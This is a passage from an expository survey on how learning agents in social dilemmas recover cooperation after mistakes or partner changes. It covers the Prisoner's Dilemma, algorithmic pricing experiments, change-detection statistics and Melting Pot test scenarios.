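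Generosity and win-stay lose-shift can both deal with misread moves. A win-stay lose-shift player who misreads a move defects by mistake in the next round, and the pair then recovers as usual. A generous player forgives the imagined defection a third of the time, so cooperation continues uninterrupted, and otherwise the pair recovers as usual. Generosity is therefore the better remedy for misread moves, while contrition is better for mistaken actions.

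An experiment meant to test execution errors can easily end up testing disagreement about the past. This happens if the experimenter overrides an agent's action but the agent's memory stores the move it chose, so the agent doesn't know that it defected. A contrite player in this position sees B's justified retaliation as an unprovoked attack, which starts an endless exchange of retaliation. Two win-stay lose-shift players still recover, but in round 3 instead of round 2.

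The right remedy also depends on whether the other players have adapted to noise. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in tournaments and simulations, generous tit-for-tat was highly effective among players that had not adapted, but contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring mutual cooperation quickly when the other players had adapted.

Errors can even help a strategy last. Without them, a population of tit-for-tat players can't keep out players who always cooperate, because the two behave identically and earn the same. Errors make them behave differently, and in Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), a modified version of tit-for-tat becomes evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few players with another strategy can't spread among those who use it. But unconditional defection can also be stable,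 so errors protect cooperation only where it is already established.

### When the players take turns

In all the trajectories so far, both players move at the same time. If two tit-for-tat players take turns instead, one mistaken defection by A leads to permanent mutual defection, because B copies A's defection, A copies B's, and so on. Win-stay lose-shift no longer corrects errors when players take turns, and after a mistake each player repeats a cycle of two defections and one act of cooperation.

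*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) compared all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can follow in this version of the game. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 3, and players made the wrong move 5% of the time without noticing. Over 100 rounds, each player would have earned 200 points if both had always cooperated. Two tit-for-tat players earned about 105 each, two win-stay lose-shift players 107 and two grim-trigger players 28.

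A strategy called Forgiver scored 175 points against a copy of itself. It answers a defection by defecting once and then cooperates in its next move, whatever the partner does, so a pair recovers from a mistake within three rounds. But a constant defector exploits Forgiver in every second round. In these games, Forgiver lost 36 points on average while the defector gained 148. The defector's score was less than the 175 points Forgiver players earned among themselves, so defectors could not take over a population of them.

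Whether Forgiver spreads depends on the benefit of cooperation. Zagorsky and colleagues simulated populations starting from 10,000 random mixtures of the 26 strategies. With a benefit of 3, 77% of the populations ended in a cooperative mixture that was about 83% Forgiver. With a benefit of 2, a third ended that way, and grim trigger took over in 52%.

If the players moved simultaneously, Forgiver would not recover from a single mistake. After A's mistake, B would defect once and return to cooperation just as A retaliated, and the two would keep defecting in turn, as a tit-for-tat pair does. Forgiver therefore corrects errors when players take turns but not when they move simultaneously, while the opposite is true of win-stay lose-shift. Most games for learning agents fit neither model exactly. The agents act at every step, but one may not see what the other has done until several steps later,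 and by then both may be responding to outdated information.

### Where learned policies break the model

The four-state chain works only if each agent's move depends on the last round alone. A network with a longer memory may return to cooperation after one defection but not after a second, and it would still pass a single-error test. If two such agents each make errors in 1% of rounds, the second error comes after about 100 rounds on average, and from then on the pair would behave like two grim-trigger players. To rule this out, an experimenter has to inject several errors in the same episode and compare the later recoveries with the first.

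Training may also leave part of the strategy undetermined. A network trained among steady cooperators has rarely encountered CD, so two training runs that score equally well may respond to it quite differently. These responses are easy to check in very simple agents. The agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained observed only the partner's last move, so testing them on each of the two possible moves reveals the whole policy, and the chain then predicts how they recover. An agent that observes a grid can face far too many situations to test them all, and an error can put it in one it has never encountered.

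The hardest assumption to replace is that cooperation is a single move an experimenter can flip. In Gathering, turning left instead of right is an error but not a defection, and firing the beam with nobody in range harms no one. To produce a real breach, the experimenter may have to put a selfish policy in control for some number of steps. The experimenter must then choose how many, and no fixed number of steps on the grid corresponds to one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

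A mistake may also change the environment permanently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are the same in the round after a mistake, but in Harvest, a patch that an agent strips by mistake won't grow back, even if the other agents forgive it.

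## Injecting errors into learned policies

One of the clearest tests of whether cooperation returns after an error comes from economics, and it uses a game that avoids most of these difficulties. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of simulated sellers to set prices. They then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period and tracked prices until they returned to their earlier level. The sellers had finished learning before the test, so any recovery had to come from the policies they already had.

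### One forced price cut

Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Each can win customers by charging less than the other, so keeping the price high counts as cooperation and undercutting as defection. A unit costs 1 to produce. The sellers would charge about 1.47 if both thought only about the current period, and about 1.9 if they maximised their joint profit. They choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.9.

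Each seller learned by Q-learning and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so a finished policy is a list of 225 prices. The sellers chose at random at first and gradually explored less. Training ended when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, which took from about 400,000 to several million periods.

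Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller after training, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit under perfect collusion. In the 1,000 runs of their main experiment, Δ averaged 85%.

The test forced one seller to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period, given its rival's usual price. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the first seller returned to its own policy in the next period. Both sellers observed the price that took effect, so they had the same record of what had happened.

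Both sellers then charged low prices in the next period and raised them again gradually. Most price wars ended after five to seven periods. Even the lowest prices were well above 1.47, but the seller that had undercut still lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Forcing the low price for five periods instead of one produced a similar pattern. With three or four sellers, the price wars tended to be longer and harsher.

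Of the familiar strategies, this behavior is closest to win-stay lose-shift, since both sellers stop cooperating and then both resume, though gradually. Tit-for-tat would have left the sellers undercutting each other in turn, and grim trigger never appeared. Calvano and colleagues attribute the absence of grim trigger to exploration during training. Sellers kept trying random prices, so a pair that could not restart cooperation would soon have lost it. These sellers had therefore met many errors before the test, unlike a network trained among steady cooperators.

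Because the policies are small, Calvano and colleagues could follow play from each of the 225 situations rather than only after a single error. In 92% of runs, every situation led back to the usual prices, and in 98% of runs, fewer than three failed to do so. Because the sellers remember only one period, a price cut after a full recovery has exactly the same effect as the first one, so a policy can't recover from the first cut but not the second.

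They also calculated that a seller could have gained 0.2% on average by switching to the best possible response to its rival's frozen policy. A pattern such as undercutting every other period, which exploits tit-for-two-tats, would therefore have gained a seller almost nothing here. These results apply to sellers that trained together, and matching them with unfamiliar rivals is a separate test.

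The sellers' cooperation in this experiment is bad for buyers. Among pairs that settled on the same price, the most common price was 1.78, about 21% more than under competition. An accidental price war helps buyers, but only until the sellers recover from it and prices rise again. The sellers reached this outcome without communicating, whereas competition law usually targets explicit agreements.

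### Is the price war a punishment?

Prices can also be high because the sellers have not learned to undercut. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which the learners chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The learners held back output, which keeps prices up, and they held back more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such learners cannot be deterring each other, because they neither remember a defection nor take its later consequences into account, so their high prices look like a failure to learn.

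Calvano and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment under conditions where punishment could not work. The profit gain was small when the sellers had no memory. It also fell as the sellers put less weight on the future, reaching 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Up to about 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from the price grid, which did not include the exact competitive price.

The other argument concerns small price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one is forced to charge 1.74 for a period. In the next period, both drop to about 1.55, far below the forced price, before they climb back. This makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain as the pair simply drifting back to its resting point, because prices should then rise after the forced cut.

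The same results suggest, however, that the policies react to any departure from the usual prices, not specifically to being undercut. After a forced cut from 1.78 to 1.43, both sellers also charge about 1.55 in the next period, so the response hardly depends on how much the offender gained. In the one run that Calvano and colleagues mapped completely, every pair of prices except the usual one led first to low prices and then back up, even when a seller had raised its price, which does its rival no harm. The sellers also learned each response to an unusual pair from only about 20 visits through random exploration.

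A rival deciding whether to undercut doesn't need to know why a price war follows, because the loss is the same either way. The explanation matters more for predicting what the sellers would do in other circumstances. For example, a rival whose costs go up could safely raise its price if the sellers punish only undercutting, but would start a price war if they react to any change.

Later work has disputed how far the finding depends on the learning algorithm. In 2021, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes analysed asynchronous algorithms, which update only their estimate for the price they actually charged. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that those algorithms explored mechanically, whereas the ones in earlier studies explored at random. They maintain that asynchronous algorithms do learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. If they are right, two sellers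 that charge the same high price could differ in whether they would punish a price cut, depending on how they explored in training. Researchers would then need to test each new algorithm with a forced deviation, because its prices alone would not show whether it punishes price cuts.

### Frozen policies with a shared reward

Most learned policies are too large to check in every situation, so experimenters have to sample. Li and colleagues did this on a very large scale in 18 tasks, including handling objects with robot hands, flying groups of small drones, and controlling traffic and power-grid voltage. All agents in a task receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense and the tasks are not social dilemmas. In this work, "cooperation" means the team's reward when nothing goes wrong.

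Li and colleagues froze the policies after training and measured two things. Robustness is the reward a team earns while a disturbance continues. To measure resilience, they let the disturbance push the team into some state s_u, started a new episode from that state with the disturbance switched off, and added up the discounted rewards from then on:

J_resilience = E[Σ γ^t r_t | s₀ = s_u].

A team can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For instance, it may still work when its sensors are slightly noisy but fail when it starts from a position it never encountered in training.

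Of the 13 disturbances, six corrupted what the agents observed, six altered their actions, and one changed physical properties such as mass. To alter actions, the experimenters mixed an agent's policy π with another policy π̂, giving επ̂ + (1 − ε)π. π̂ was either random or chosen to do damage. They set ε to 0.1 when they disturbed every agent and to 0.2 when they disturbed only one.

The headline figure of 82,620 experiments is the number of tests rather than training runs. There were 34 configurations, 18 tasks and 5 random seeds, which makes 3,060 sets of trained agents. Each set went through 27 tests: one undisturbed, 13 of robustness and 13 of resilience. Only the resilience tests measured recovery, but there were 39,780 of them, which is still an unusually large number.

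Teams that earned more in undisturbed play also tended to recover better from mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. A team's robustness and resilience could still rise or fall during training after its ordinary reward had levelled off. Two saved versions of the same agents may therefore earn the same reward in undisturbed play but recover differently from disturbances.

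Agents that coped with one kind of error did not necessarily cope with another. Results for disturbed actions, observations and environments were only weakly related, and so were results for disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them. Training seems to explain part of this, since the agents, like the sellers, did best with the sort of error they had practised on. MADDPG, which adds noise to actions throughout training, coped better with altered actions. MAPPO and HAPPO, whose policies become more predictable during training, coped better with corrupted observations.

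Li and colleagues chose the best training settings for each task, which raised resilience by 60% on average. They chose the settings using the same scores they reported, so the gain may be smaller in new tests. The result still shows that poor recovery can come from details of training and isn't necessarily a fixed property of a learning method.

The advice to test different errors separately and to disturb one agent as well as all of them should carry over to social dilemmas. The resilience test carries over less well because it starts a new episode. If the agents' memories are also reset, even a grim-trigger agent will cooperate again. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an error changes only the record of past moves, so erasing that record leaves nothing to recover from. In Harvest, the test could show whether agents let a damaged orchard regrow, but not whether they forgive the agent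 that damaged it.

Shared rewards also remove the hardest part of recovery in a social dilemma. A teammate that makes a mistake loses as much as everyone else, so the others don't need to deter it and can safely keep cooperating. High resilience in these tasks is therefore weak evidence about agents whose partners could gain by exploiting their continued cooperation.

### Noise while the agents learn

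An agent that is still learning faces an additional risk, because errors can change its policy. If its partner often fails to cooperate, it may learn that cooperation doesn't pay. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, examine this in the Stag Hunt. One set of payoffs in the paper gives each hunter 5 for catching a stag together, 2 for hunting hare and −5 for hunting stag alone. Hunting stag is then worthwhile only if the partner does so with a probability of at least

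p\* = (2 − (−5))/(5 − (−5)) = 0.7.

If noise lowers the partner's rate of hunting stag below 70%, an agent that maximises its average reward learns to hunt hare. If the partner is also learning, it then has less reason to hunt stag, and neither agent has an incentive to switch back alone.

Ganguly and colleagues show that making the agent more cautious makes it less likely to cooperate. Only the stag hunter's payoff depends on the partner, so an agent that dislikes uncertain payoffs places less value on hunting stag but values the other action the same. With these payoffs, an agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the expected payoff of hunting stag would choose it only if its partner hunted stag at least 94% of the time.

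Their own method, RATTL, leaves the payoffs unchanged and adjusts how much the agent learns from each round. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts stag. After hunting stag itself, it multiplies its learning update by a trust factor

τ = 1/(1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)).

Updates after hunting hare keep their full size. The product p̂(1 − p̂) is largest, at 1/4, when the partner is completely unpredictable. A β of 1 therefore shrinks the stag updates by at most 20%, and a β of −1 enlarges them by at most a third.

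The agents trained with PPO for 3,000 episodes against a partner that did not learn and whose mixed strategy, its probability of choosing each action, kept changing at random. In the main noise test, the experimenters also added normally distributed noise to that strategy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1. The noise lasted throughout, and learning was on. They measured how often the agent hunted stag and calculated two welfare ratios. The price of paranoia (PoP) compares the welfare achieved with what the agent's most cautious strategy, always hunting hare, would produce. The price of anarchy (PoA) divides the best possible welfare by the welfare achieved. With the stronger noise, the results were:

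| Agent | Rounds hunting stag | PoP (higher is better) | PoA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATTL, β = 1 ("risk-seeking") | above 92% | 2.88 | 1.85 |
| Plain PPO | about 75% | 2.51 | 2.13 |
| RATTL, β = −1 ("risk-averse") | about 10% | 1.27 | 4.23 |

The two ratios multiply to about 5.3 in every row, so they are a single measure expressed in two ways and not separate evidence.

The differences between the agents are large, but noise doesn't seem to have caused them. The agent with β = −1 also settled on hare without added noise. Plain PPO hunted stag in about 63% of rounds without added noise, less often than with it. No agent reached stable cooperation and then faced a disturbance that later stopped, so the experiment measures how much cooperation agents learn under noise, not whether they regain it after a disturbance.

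It is also unclear which attitude to risk the results favour. The table follows the labels of the main experiment, but elsewhere the paper calls agents with a positive β risk-averse. In another experiment, which uses these reversed labels, the partner's noise was 40%, and stag play fell to about 50% for agents with β = 1 and β = 2 but stayed above 90% for agents with β = −1 and risk-neutral agents. As reported, the two experiments favour opposite signs of β.

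The theory behind RATTL doesn't resolve this. Ganguly and colleagues argue that a positive β lowers the threshold p\*, so the agent keeps cooperating with less reliable partners. For the payoffs above and β = 1, their formula lowers it from 0.70 to 0.68, although their table gives 0.58. Even the smaller change is doubtful, because at the threshold hunting stag and hunting hare both earn the agent's average reward. The agent learns from the difference between a reward and that average, so the expected update from each action is zero, and multiplying one of the updates by τ leaves it at zero.

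A stag rate of 92% isn't necessarily a good response to such a partner, either. If symmetrical noise made the partner hunt stag half the time, hunting stag would earn the agent an average of 0 per round with these payoffs, while hunting hare would earn it 2. The agent's high stag rate could reflect a commitment to cooperation or a failure to detect what its partner was doing.

### Learning to cooperate again

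To test whether further learning can restore cooperation, an experimenter has to disturb agents that already cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, did this in simulated populations by changing the agents' strategies rather than their individual moves, then letting them continue learning.

Their agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone in the population. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, and in most simulations c/b is 1/2. Each agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. At each learning step, every agent shifts p and q in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest, and its learning rate η determines how far they move.

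Whether an agent gains by cooperating more depends on its partner's responsiveness, r = p − q. One more act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by c but raises the partner's probability of cooperating by r, which adds br to the agent's expected payoff. The agent therefore gains if r is greater than c/b and loses if r is smaller.

Wolfe and Plotkin first started populations of 2,500 agents from random strategies. When all agents had the same learning rate, 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the agents approached generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of about one half. In both cases forgiveness collapsed first. In the populations with varied rates, fast learners also stopped reciprocating cooperation, but some slow learners had barely changed their strategies by then. These slow learners later became less forgiving too, but they still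 answered cooperation with cooperation. Enough such agents make it worthwhile for the others to cooperate again.

In this version of generous tit-for-tat, r is exactly c/b, so a partner earns the same whatever it does and nobody has a reason to change. In one test, Wolfe and Plotkin raised every agent's forgiveness by one millionth. Even this small increase put r just below c/b, so each agent could gain by cooperating a little less.

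With a uniform learning rate, the agents can never get back. They all have the same strategy and make the same change, so they remain identical. Before the limits on p and q come into play, one learning step changes the distance between r and c/b to

r′ − c/b = (r − c/b) × [1 − ηb(1 − p − q)/((1 − r)²(1 + r))].

If ηb ≤ (1 − c/b)², the factor in square brackets is positive, so r stays below c/b. Every agent then keeps lowering p and q unless they are already at their minimum. The condition holds for b = 1, c = 1/2 and η = 0.2, since 0.2 < 0.25. In the simulation, the agents lost all their forgiveness, after which another of the paper's theorems guarantees that they end up always defecting.

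The same change also upset the population with varied learning rates, but that population returned to generous tit-for-tat after a long detour and some diminishing swings. Its agents changed their strategies by different amounts, so they no longer shared one, and slow learners again preserved enough reciprocity to make cooperation beneficial.

Wolfe and Plotkin then tried less uniform disturbances. For each learning regime, they took 500 populations of 250 agents and shifted the strategies of a random share of the agents by random amounts of up to 0.01. Every agent in every population returned to full reciprocity when learning rates varied, but none did when the rates were uniform. Only the simulations support these results, because the proof assumes that every agent moves to the same new strategy.

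The impossibility result also assumes that agents calculate their best direction exactly. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to each update, populations with uniform learning rates approached generous tit-for-tat from random starting strategies. They don't report whether noise also helps such a population after a disturbance, but the noise creates the differences between agents that the proof rules out.

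These differences do little to help a single pair cooperate. Among 1,000 isolated pairs with noisy updates, nearly 99% fell below 5% cooperation. In populations of ten with varied learning rates, the outcome often depended on chance, whereas in populations of 1,000 the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost fully determined it. The result may therefore have little bearing on the two-player games in which researchers most often test for recovery.

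Recovery by learning also differs from the sellers' return to high prices, which took a few periods and no change of policy. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents had to change their policies over many learning steps, each based on long-run payoffs against the whole population. A strategy that recovers from errors when policies are fixed can even fail to sustain cooperation when agents keep learning. If two agents play generous tit-for-tat with r = 1/2 and learning is off, the effect of a mistaken defection halves every round, and an extra millionth of forgiveness makes no noticeable difference. In a population that keeps learning at a uniform rate, that extra millionth is enough to end cooperation permanently.

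## Changing the partner during play

A cooperating pair does best to carry on as before after a mistake, but an agent that does so after a change of partner can lose points. If a partner that used to cooperate now defects in every round, then under Axelrod's payoffs, each time the agent cooperates it scores 1 point less than if it had defected, and the partner scores 4 more. The agent has to notice the change before it can respond, and a new defector's first move looks exactly like a mistake by the old cooperator.

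### Estimating how cooperative a partner is

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, built an agent for this problem and tested it with a partner that kept switching between cooperation and defection. They used a version of Gathering and a game of their own, Apple-Pear. In Apple-Pear, one agent earns 1 point for an apple and half a point for a pear, the other earns the reverse, and each loses 0.01 points per move. An agent cooperates by leaving alone the fruit that is worth more to the other agent.

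They first trained a cooperative policy π_c and a defecting policy π_d, by varying how much each agent's reward counted during training. They then mixed the two. A policy with cooperation degree w chooses actions with the probabilities

π_w = wπ_c + (1 − w)π_d.

The degrees only rank policies. A policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not twice as cooperative.

An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, estimated the partner's degree of cooperation. It was trained only on recordings of fully cooperative and fully defecting play, yet its output also rose almost linearly with the true degree of the mixed policies. In Apple-Pear, it used three to eight successive states of the game. In Gathering, it needed 40 to 70 because the main clue is how often the partner fires its beam.

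During play, the agent keeps a running estimate of how cooperative its partner is, moving it a fraction α of the way towards the detector's latest output at each update. It then plays the mixture slightly more cooperative than that estimate. Two agents that matched each other exactly could stay at whatever level of cooperation they started with. With this small extra cooperation, pairs in which both agents began by defecting ended in full cooperation. The networks don't change during play, so all the adaptation comes from the running estimate.

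In the switching test, the partner alternated between π_c and π_d without warning. It switched every 110 episodes in the main Apple-Pear result and every 50 to 200 episodes in other runs. For Gathering, the paper's captions give the interval as 300 steps, while its text gives it in episodes. The difference matters because α was only 0.02 in Gathering. Even with a perfect detector, the estimate would need about 114 steps to cover 90% of a change, which is more than a third of a 300-step phase but a tiny fraction of 300 episodes.

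In both games, the agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair together earned more than if the agent had always defected. Wang and colleagues conclude that their agent avoids exploitation and still seeks cooperation. But each comparison uses the baseline that is easier to beat. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the problem. Suppose that a partner cooperates in half of all rounds and defects in the other half, on a fixed timetable. With Axelrod's payoffs, the averages per round are:

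| Agent | Own points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Always defect | 3 | 3.5 |
| Match the partner perfectly | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The coin-tosser ignores its partner but passes both comparisons, by wider margins than the agent that matches perfectly. This happens because the partner follows its timetable whatever the agent does, so the agent gets no extra reward for responding to it. The numbers would differ in the two grid games, but in those games too, rewards alone can't show that the agent noticed the switches.

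The detector became less accurate when the partner switched more often, which is better evidence that the agent was at least tracking something. The agent took time to adjust, and by then the partner was sometimes about to switch again. The partner was easy to track, however, because it switched between the same two policies that had supplied the detector's training data.

### Reacting quickly without overreacting

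As with amTFT's debit threshold, a more patient agent punishes fewer mistakes but gives a real defector more free rounds. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, when E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum statistic for inspecting factory output. Morri and colleagues use it for the running total that makes their agent turn hostile once it passes a threshold:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + δ_t),

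where δ_t is the value the agent expected from a cooperative partner's move minus the value of the move the partner made.

A numerical example shows how the threshold works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Morri and colleagues used, the agent earns 3 points more when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects, whatever the agent does. The agent has no access to the partner's policy, so it uses its own cooperative policy as the standard. If this policy defects in 10% of rounds and only the current round's payoffs count, each defection by the partner raises G by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and each act of cooperation lowers it by 0.3.

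If G is at zero when the partner starts to defect in every round, a threshold of 2 triggers an alarm after one defection, a threshold of 5 after two and a threshold of 8 after three. If the partner hasn't changed but defects by mistake in 10% of rounds, the average time until a false alarm is 10, 44 and 102 rounds respectively, so even the agent with the highest threshold will punish a partner that hasn't changed about once in a hundred rounds.

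Raising the threshold helps only slowly because G has no tendency to fall while the partner behaves as expected. On average, it changes by 0.1 × 2.7 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0 per round, so sooner or later chance carries it over any threshold. The textbook remedy is to subtract a fixed allowance from every δ. With an allowance of 1.2, each defection adds 1.5 and each act of cooperation subtracts 1.5. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 then give alarms after the same one, two and three defections:

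| Defections before a true alarm | Rounds to a false alarm, no allowance | Rounds to a false alarm, allowance of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 44 | 110 |
| 3 | 102 | 1,020 |

The allowance makes subtler exploitation harder to detect, though. If the partner starts to defect in 40% of rounds, the agent with the allowance and the highest threshold takes about 21 rounds on average to react, compared with about 10 for the agent without the allowance. No setting is best for every kind of change, so a test that uses only an abrupt switch to constant defection favours agents tuned to such switches.

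Morri and colleagues do not analyse this trade-off. In their matrix games, the agent spent almost all its time in cooperative mode by the end of training, so false alarms must have been rare. But its partner was a learner that had settled into cooperation, and they did not then switch that partner's strategy. The agent also stops updating G during a punishment, so it can't detect during that time that its partner has started cooperating again.

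Bayesian policy reuse, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues adapted to switching opponents in 2016, replaces the single alarm with a probability for each known type of partner. The agent has a good response to each type, so it can do more than choose between trust and hostility. After every observation, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule and plays the response with the highest expected reward.

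A long record of cooperation can make such an agent slow to detect that its partner has changed. Suppose its library contains a cooperator who defects in 10% of rounds and a defector who defects in 90%. Each defection multiplies the odds of facing the defector by nine, and each act of cooperation divides them by nine. If the agent starts from even odds and sees 18 acts of cooperation and 2 defections, and the partner then switches to the defector type, it takes 16 defections in a row to bring the odds back to even. If the agent assumes a 1% chance of a switch in every round, it never becomes that certain, and three defections in a row are enough for it to conclude that the partner has changed. It still can't recognise a type that is missing from its library.

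### Melting Pot's ten partners

Many learned policies have no explicit detector for a change of partner, so whether they can handle one has to be tested. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest set of ready-made partners, in a suite of more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Researchers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like, then test them with bots that the agents never met in training. The score is the average reward of the tested agents, so a good result requires them to cope with unfamiliar partners in a familiar environment.

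The suite's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma takes place on a map, where two players collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive a reward based on what they hold. A player with g green and r red units counts as cooperating with probability g/(g + r), and the reward is the expected value under Axelrod's payoffs. Everyone starts with one unit of each kind, so a player who picks up five green units cooperates with probability 6/7. Two such players earn 2.84 points each. If one of them picks up five red units instead, that player earns 4.16 and the other 0.59. Holdings reset after each encounter, and trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters in an episode.

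A player can see its own holdings but not its partner's. It has to work out what the partner is doing from the resources it sees the partner collect or from the rewards.

Each bot is a trained network controlled by a script, which Agapiou and colleagues call a puppet. Its designers first train the network to pursue whichever goal it receives as an extra input, such as collecting one kind of resource, and change the goal at random. During the test, a short program sets the goal using rules of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour". This lets an experimenter specify when a partner will change its strategy, even though cooperation takes many steps. The network may carry out the script imperfectly, so some unplanned errors remain.

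There are ten scenarios for the repeated dilemma:

| Scenario | The partner |
|---|---|
| 0 | always cooperates or always defects, chosen at random |
| 1 | cooperates |
| 2 | defects |
| 3 | cooperates until the first defection, then defects for ever |
| 4 | cooperates until the second defection, then defects for ever |
| 5 | plays tit-for-tat |
| 6 | plays tit-for-tat but sometimes defects by mistake |
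| 7 | cooperates for a while, then defects |
| 8 | defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat |
| 9 | defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat with mistakes |

Only the partners in scenarios 7, 8 and 9 switch to a different strategy. In scenario 7 the partner switches regardless of what the agent does, while in scenarios 8 and 9 it changes strategy only if the agent triggers the switch.

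We can work out how simple strategies would do if every player were fully committed to its choice. Suppose that there are 50 rounds, that the partner in scenario 7 turns after 25, and that the partner in scenario 8 reforms after a single punishment and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent's total points are:

| Agent | Scenario 5 | Scenario 7 | Scenario 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 75 | 0 |
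| Always defect | 54 | 150 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 99 | 49 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 99 | 49 |

In scenario 7, tit-for-tat loses one round and then protects itself, which is the behaviour Agapiou and colleagues recommend. But an agent that always defects scores much higher without detecting the switch. A high score could therefore come from detecting the switch or from always defecting, and only the agent's behaviour before the switch can show which.

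The Stag Hunt version of this scenario avoids the problem. With the payoffs Leibo and colleagues gave that game (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), always hunting stag and always hunting hare each earn 100 points over the same 50 rounds. An agent that hunts stag until the partner defects, and switches to hare one round later, earns 124 because the best move changes when the partner's behavior does.

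Scenario 8 is the most demanding of the ten. Tit-for-tat reforms the partner by retaliating, but then the two copy each other's defections for the rest of the game. (If the reformed partner opened with cooperation instead, they would take turns defecting.) An agent has to punish once and then be the first to cooperate. If it keeps cooperating after that, it earns 142 points, almost three times as much as any strategy in the table. Unlike in scenario 7, an agent can't do well here by ignoring its partner.

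Scenario 6 tests forgiveness with a noisy partner, but an agent that is indifferent to defection can also do well. If the partner defects by mistake in 10% of rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 2.7 points per round, because the partner copies its cooperation the rest of the time. Strict tit-for-tat ends up in permanent mutual defection, because the partner never cooperates by mistake. An agent would have to do well in both scenarios 6 and 8 to show that it forgives mistakes and still punishes exploitation.

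### How trained agents and language models did

Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement learning methods for a billion steps each. They also trained "prosocial" versions, which received the group's average reward instead of their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games, prosocial agents were among the best. The partners in scenarios 3 to 6 all reward cooperation, so these agents could have done well without noticing any change. We can't tell from the averages across scenarios whether they noticed.

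The scale is another complication, because cooperating can lower an agent's score. A normalised score of 0 usually corresponds to the reward of an agent that acts at random, and 1 to that of an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario. Against the steady cooperator of scenario 1, an agent must defect throughout to score 1, so one that cooperated to the end would score lower.

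*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 in the same ten scenarios. The agent writes guesses about the partner's strategy in plain language, uses each guess to predict the partner's next action, and bases its plans on the guess that predicts best. Each guess has a value V, which moves 30% of the way towards 1 after a correct prediction and 30% of the way towards −1 after a wrong one. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent relies on that guess until V falls below 0.7.

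These settings make the agent quick to doubt its guesses. If V starts at 0, a guess needs four correct predictions in a row to pass. Even when V is almost 1, a single wrong prediction cuts it to about 0.4, and the agent then abandons the guess unless two correct predictions restore it. One error by a noisy partner is therefore enough to make the agent briefly doubt a correct guess. While no guess passes, the agent works from its newest one, so a false alarm does less harm than a fixed period of punishment would.

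The agent earned the highest reward of any method in five of the ten scenarios, including both scenarios with tit-for-tat partners. Cross and colleagues report that it forgave enough to avoid the cycles of alternating defection that other language-model agents got stuck in. In scenarios 8 and 9 it defected until the partner reformed and then returned to cooperation, a sequence that tit-for-tat can't manage. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments of an agent adapting to a partner's change of strategy, although it rests on five episodes per scenario.

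OPRE, one of the reinforcement learning methods from the original Melting Pot tests, still earned the highest overall reward. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE gathered resources more efficiently, while the GPT-4 agent often crossed the map for resources it could have collected nearer its starting point. They also point out that fixed rules, such as always defecting, can earn high rewards in this game without any insight into the partner. Because reward depends on both navigating the map and understanding the partner, it underrates an agent that is good only at understanding the partner. Models newer than GPT-4 may navigate better.

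### Replacing the partner with a stranger

When a different agent replaces the partner, the history with the old partner may be misleading. Past play can still be useful if the tested agent has watched the newcomer deal with others. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, tested this with groups of three agents. In each round, two of them played the Prisoner's Dilemma while all three observed the moves.

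Baker's training method deliberately made partners unpredictable. In every episode, agents shared random portions of their rewards with one another, and each received only a noisy reading of who shared with whom. Agents therefore couldn't be sure whether a partner was a friend and had to judge from its behaviour. The tests removed both the sharing and the uncertainty, so the agents played the ordinary game.

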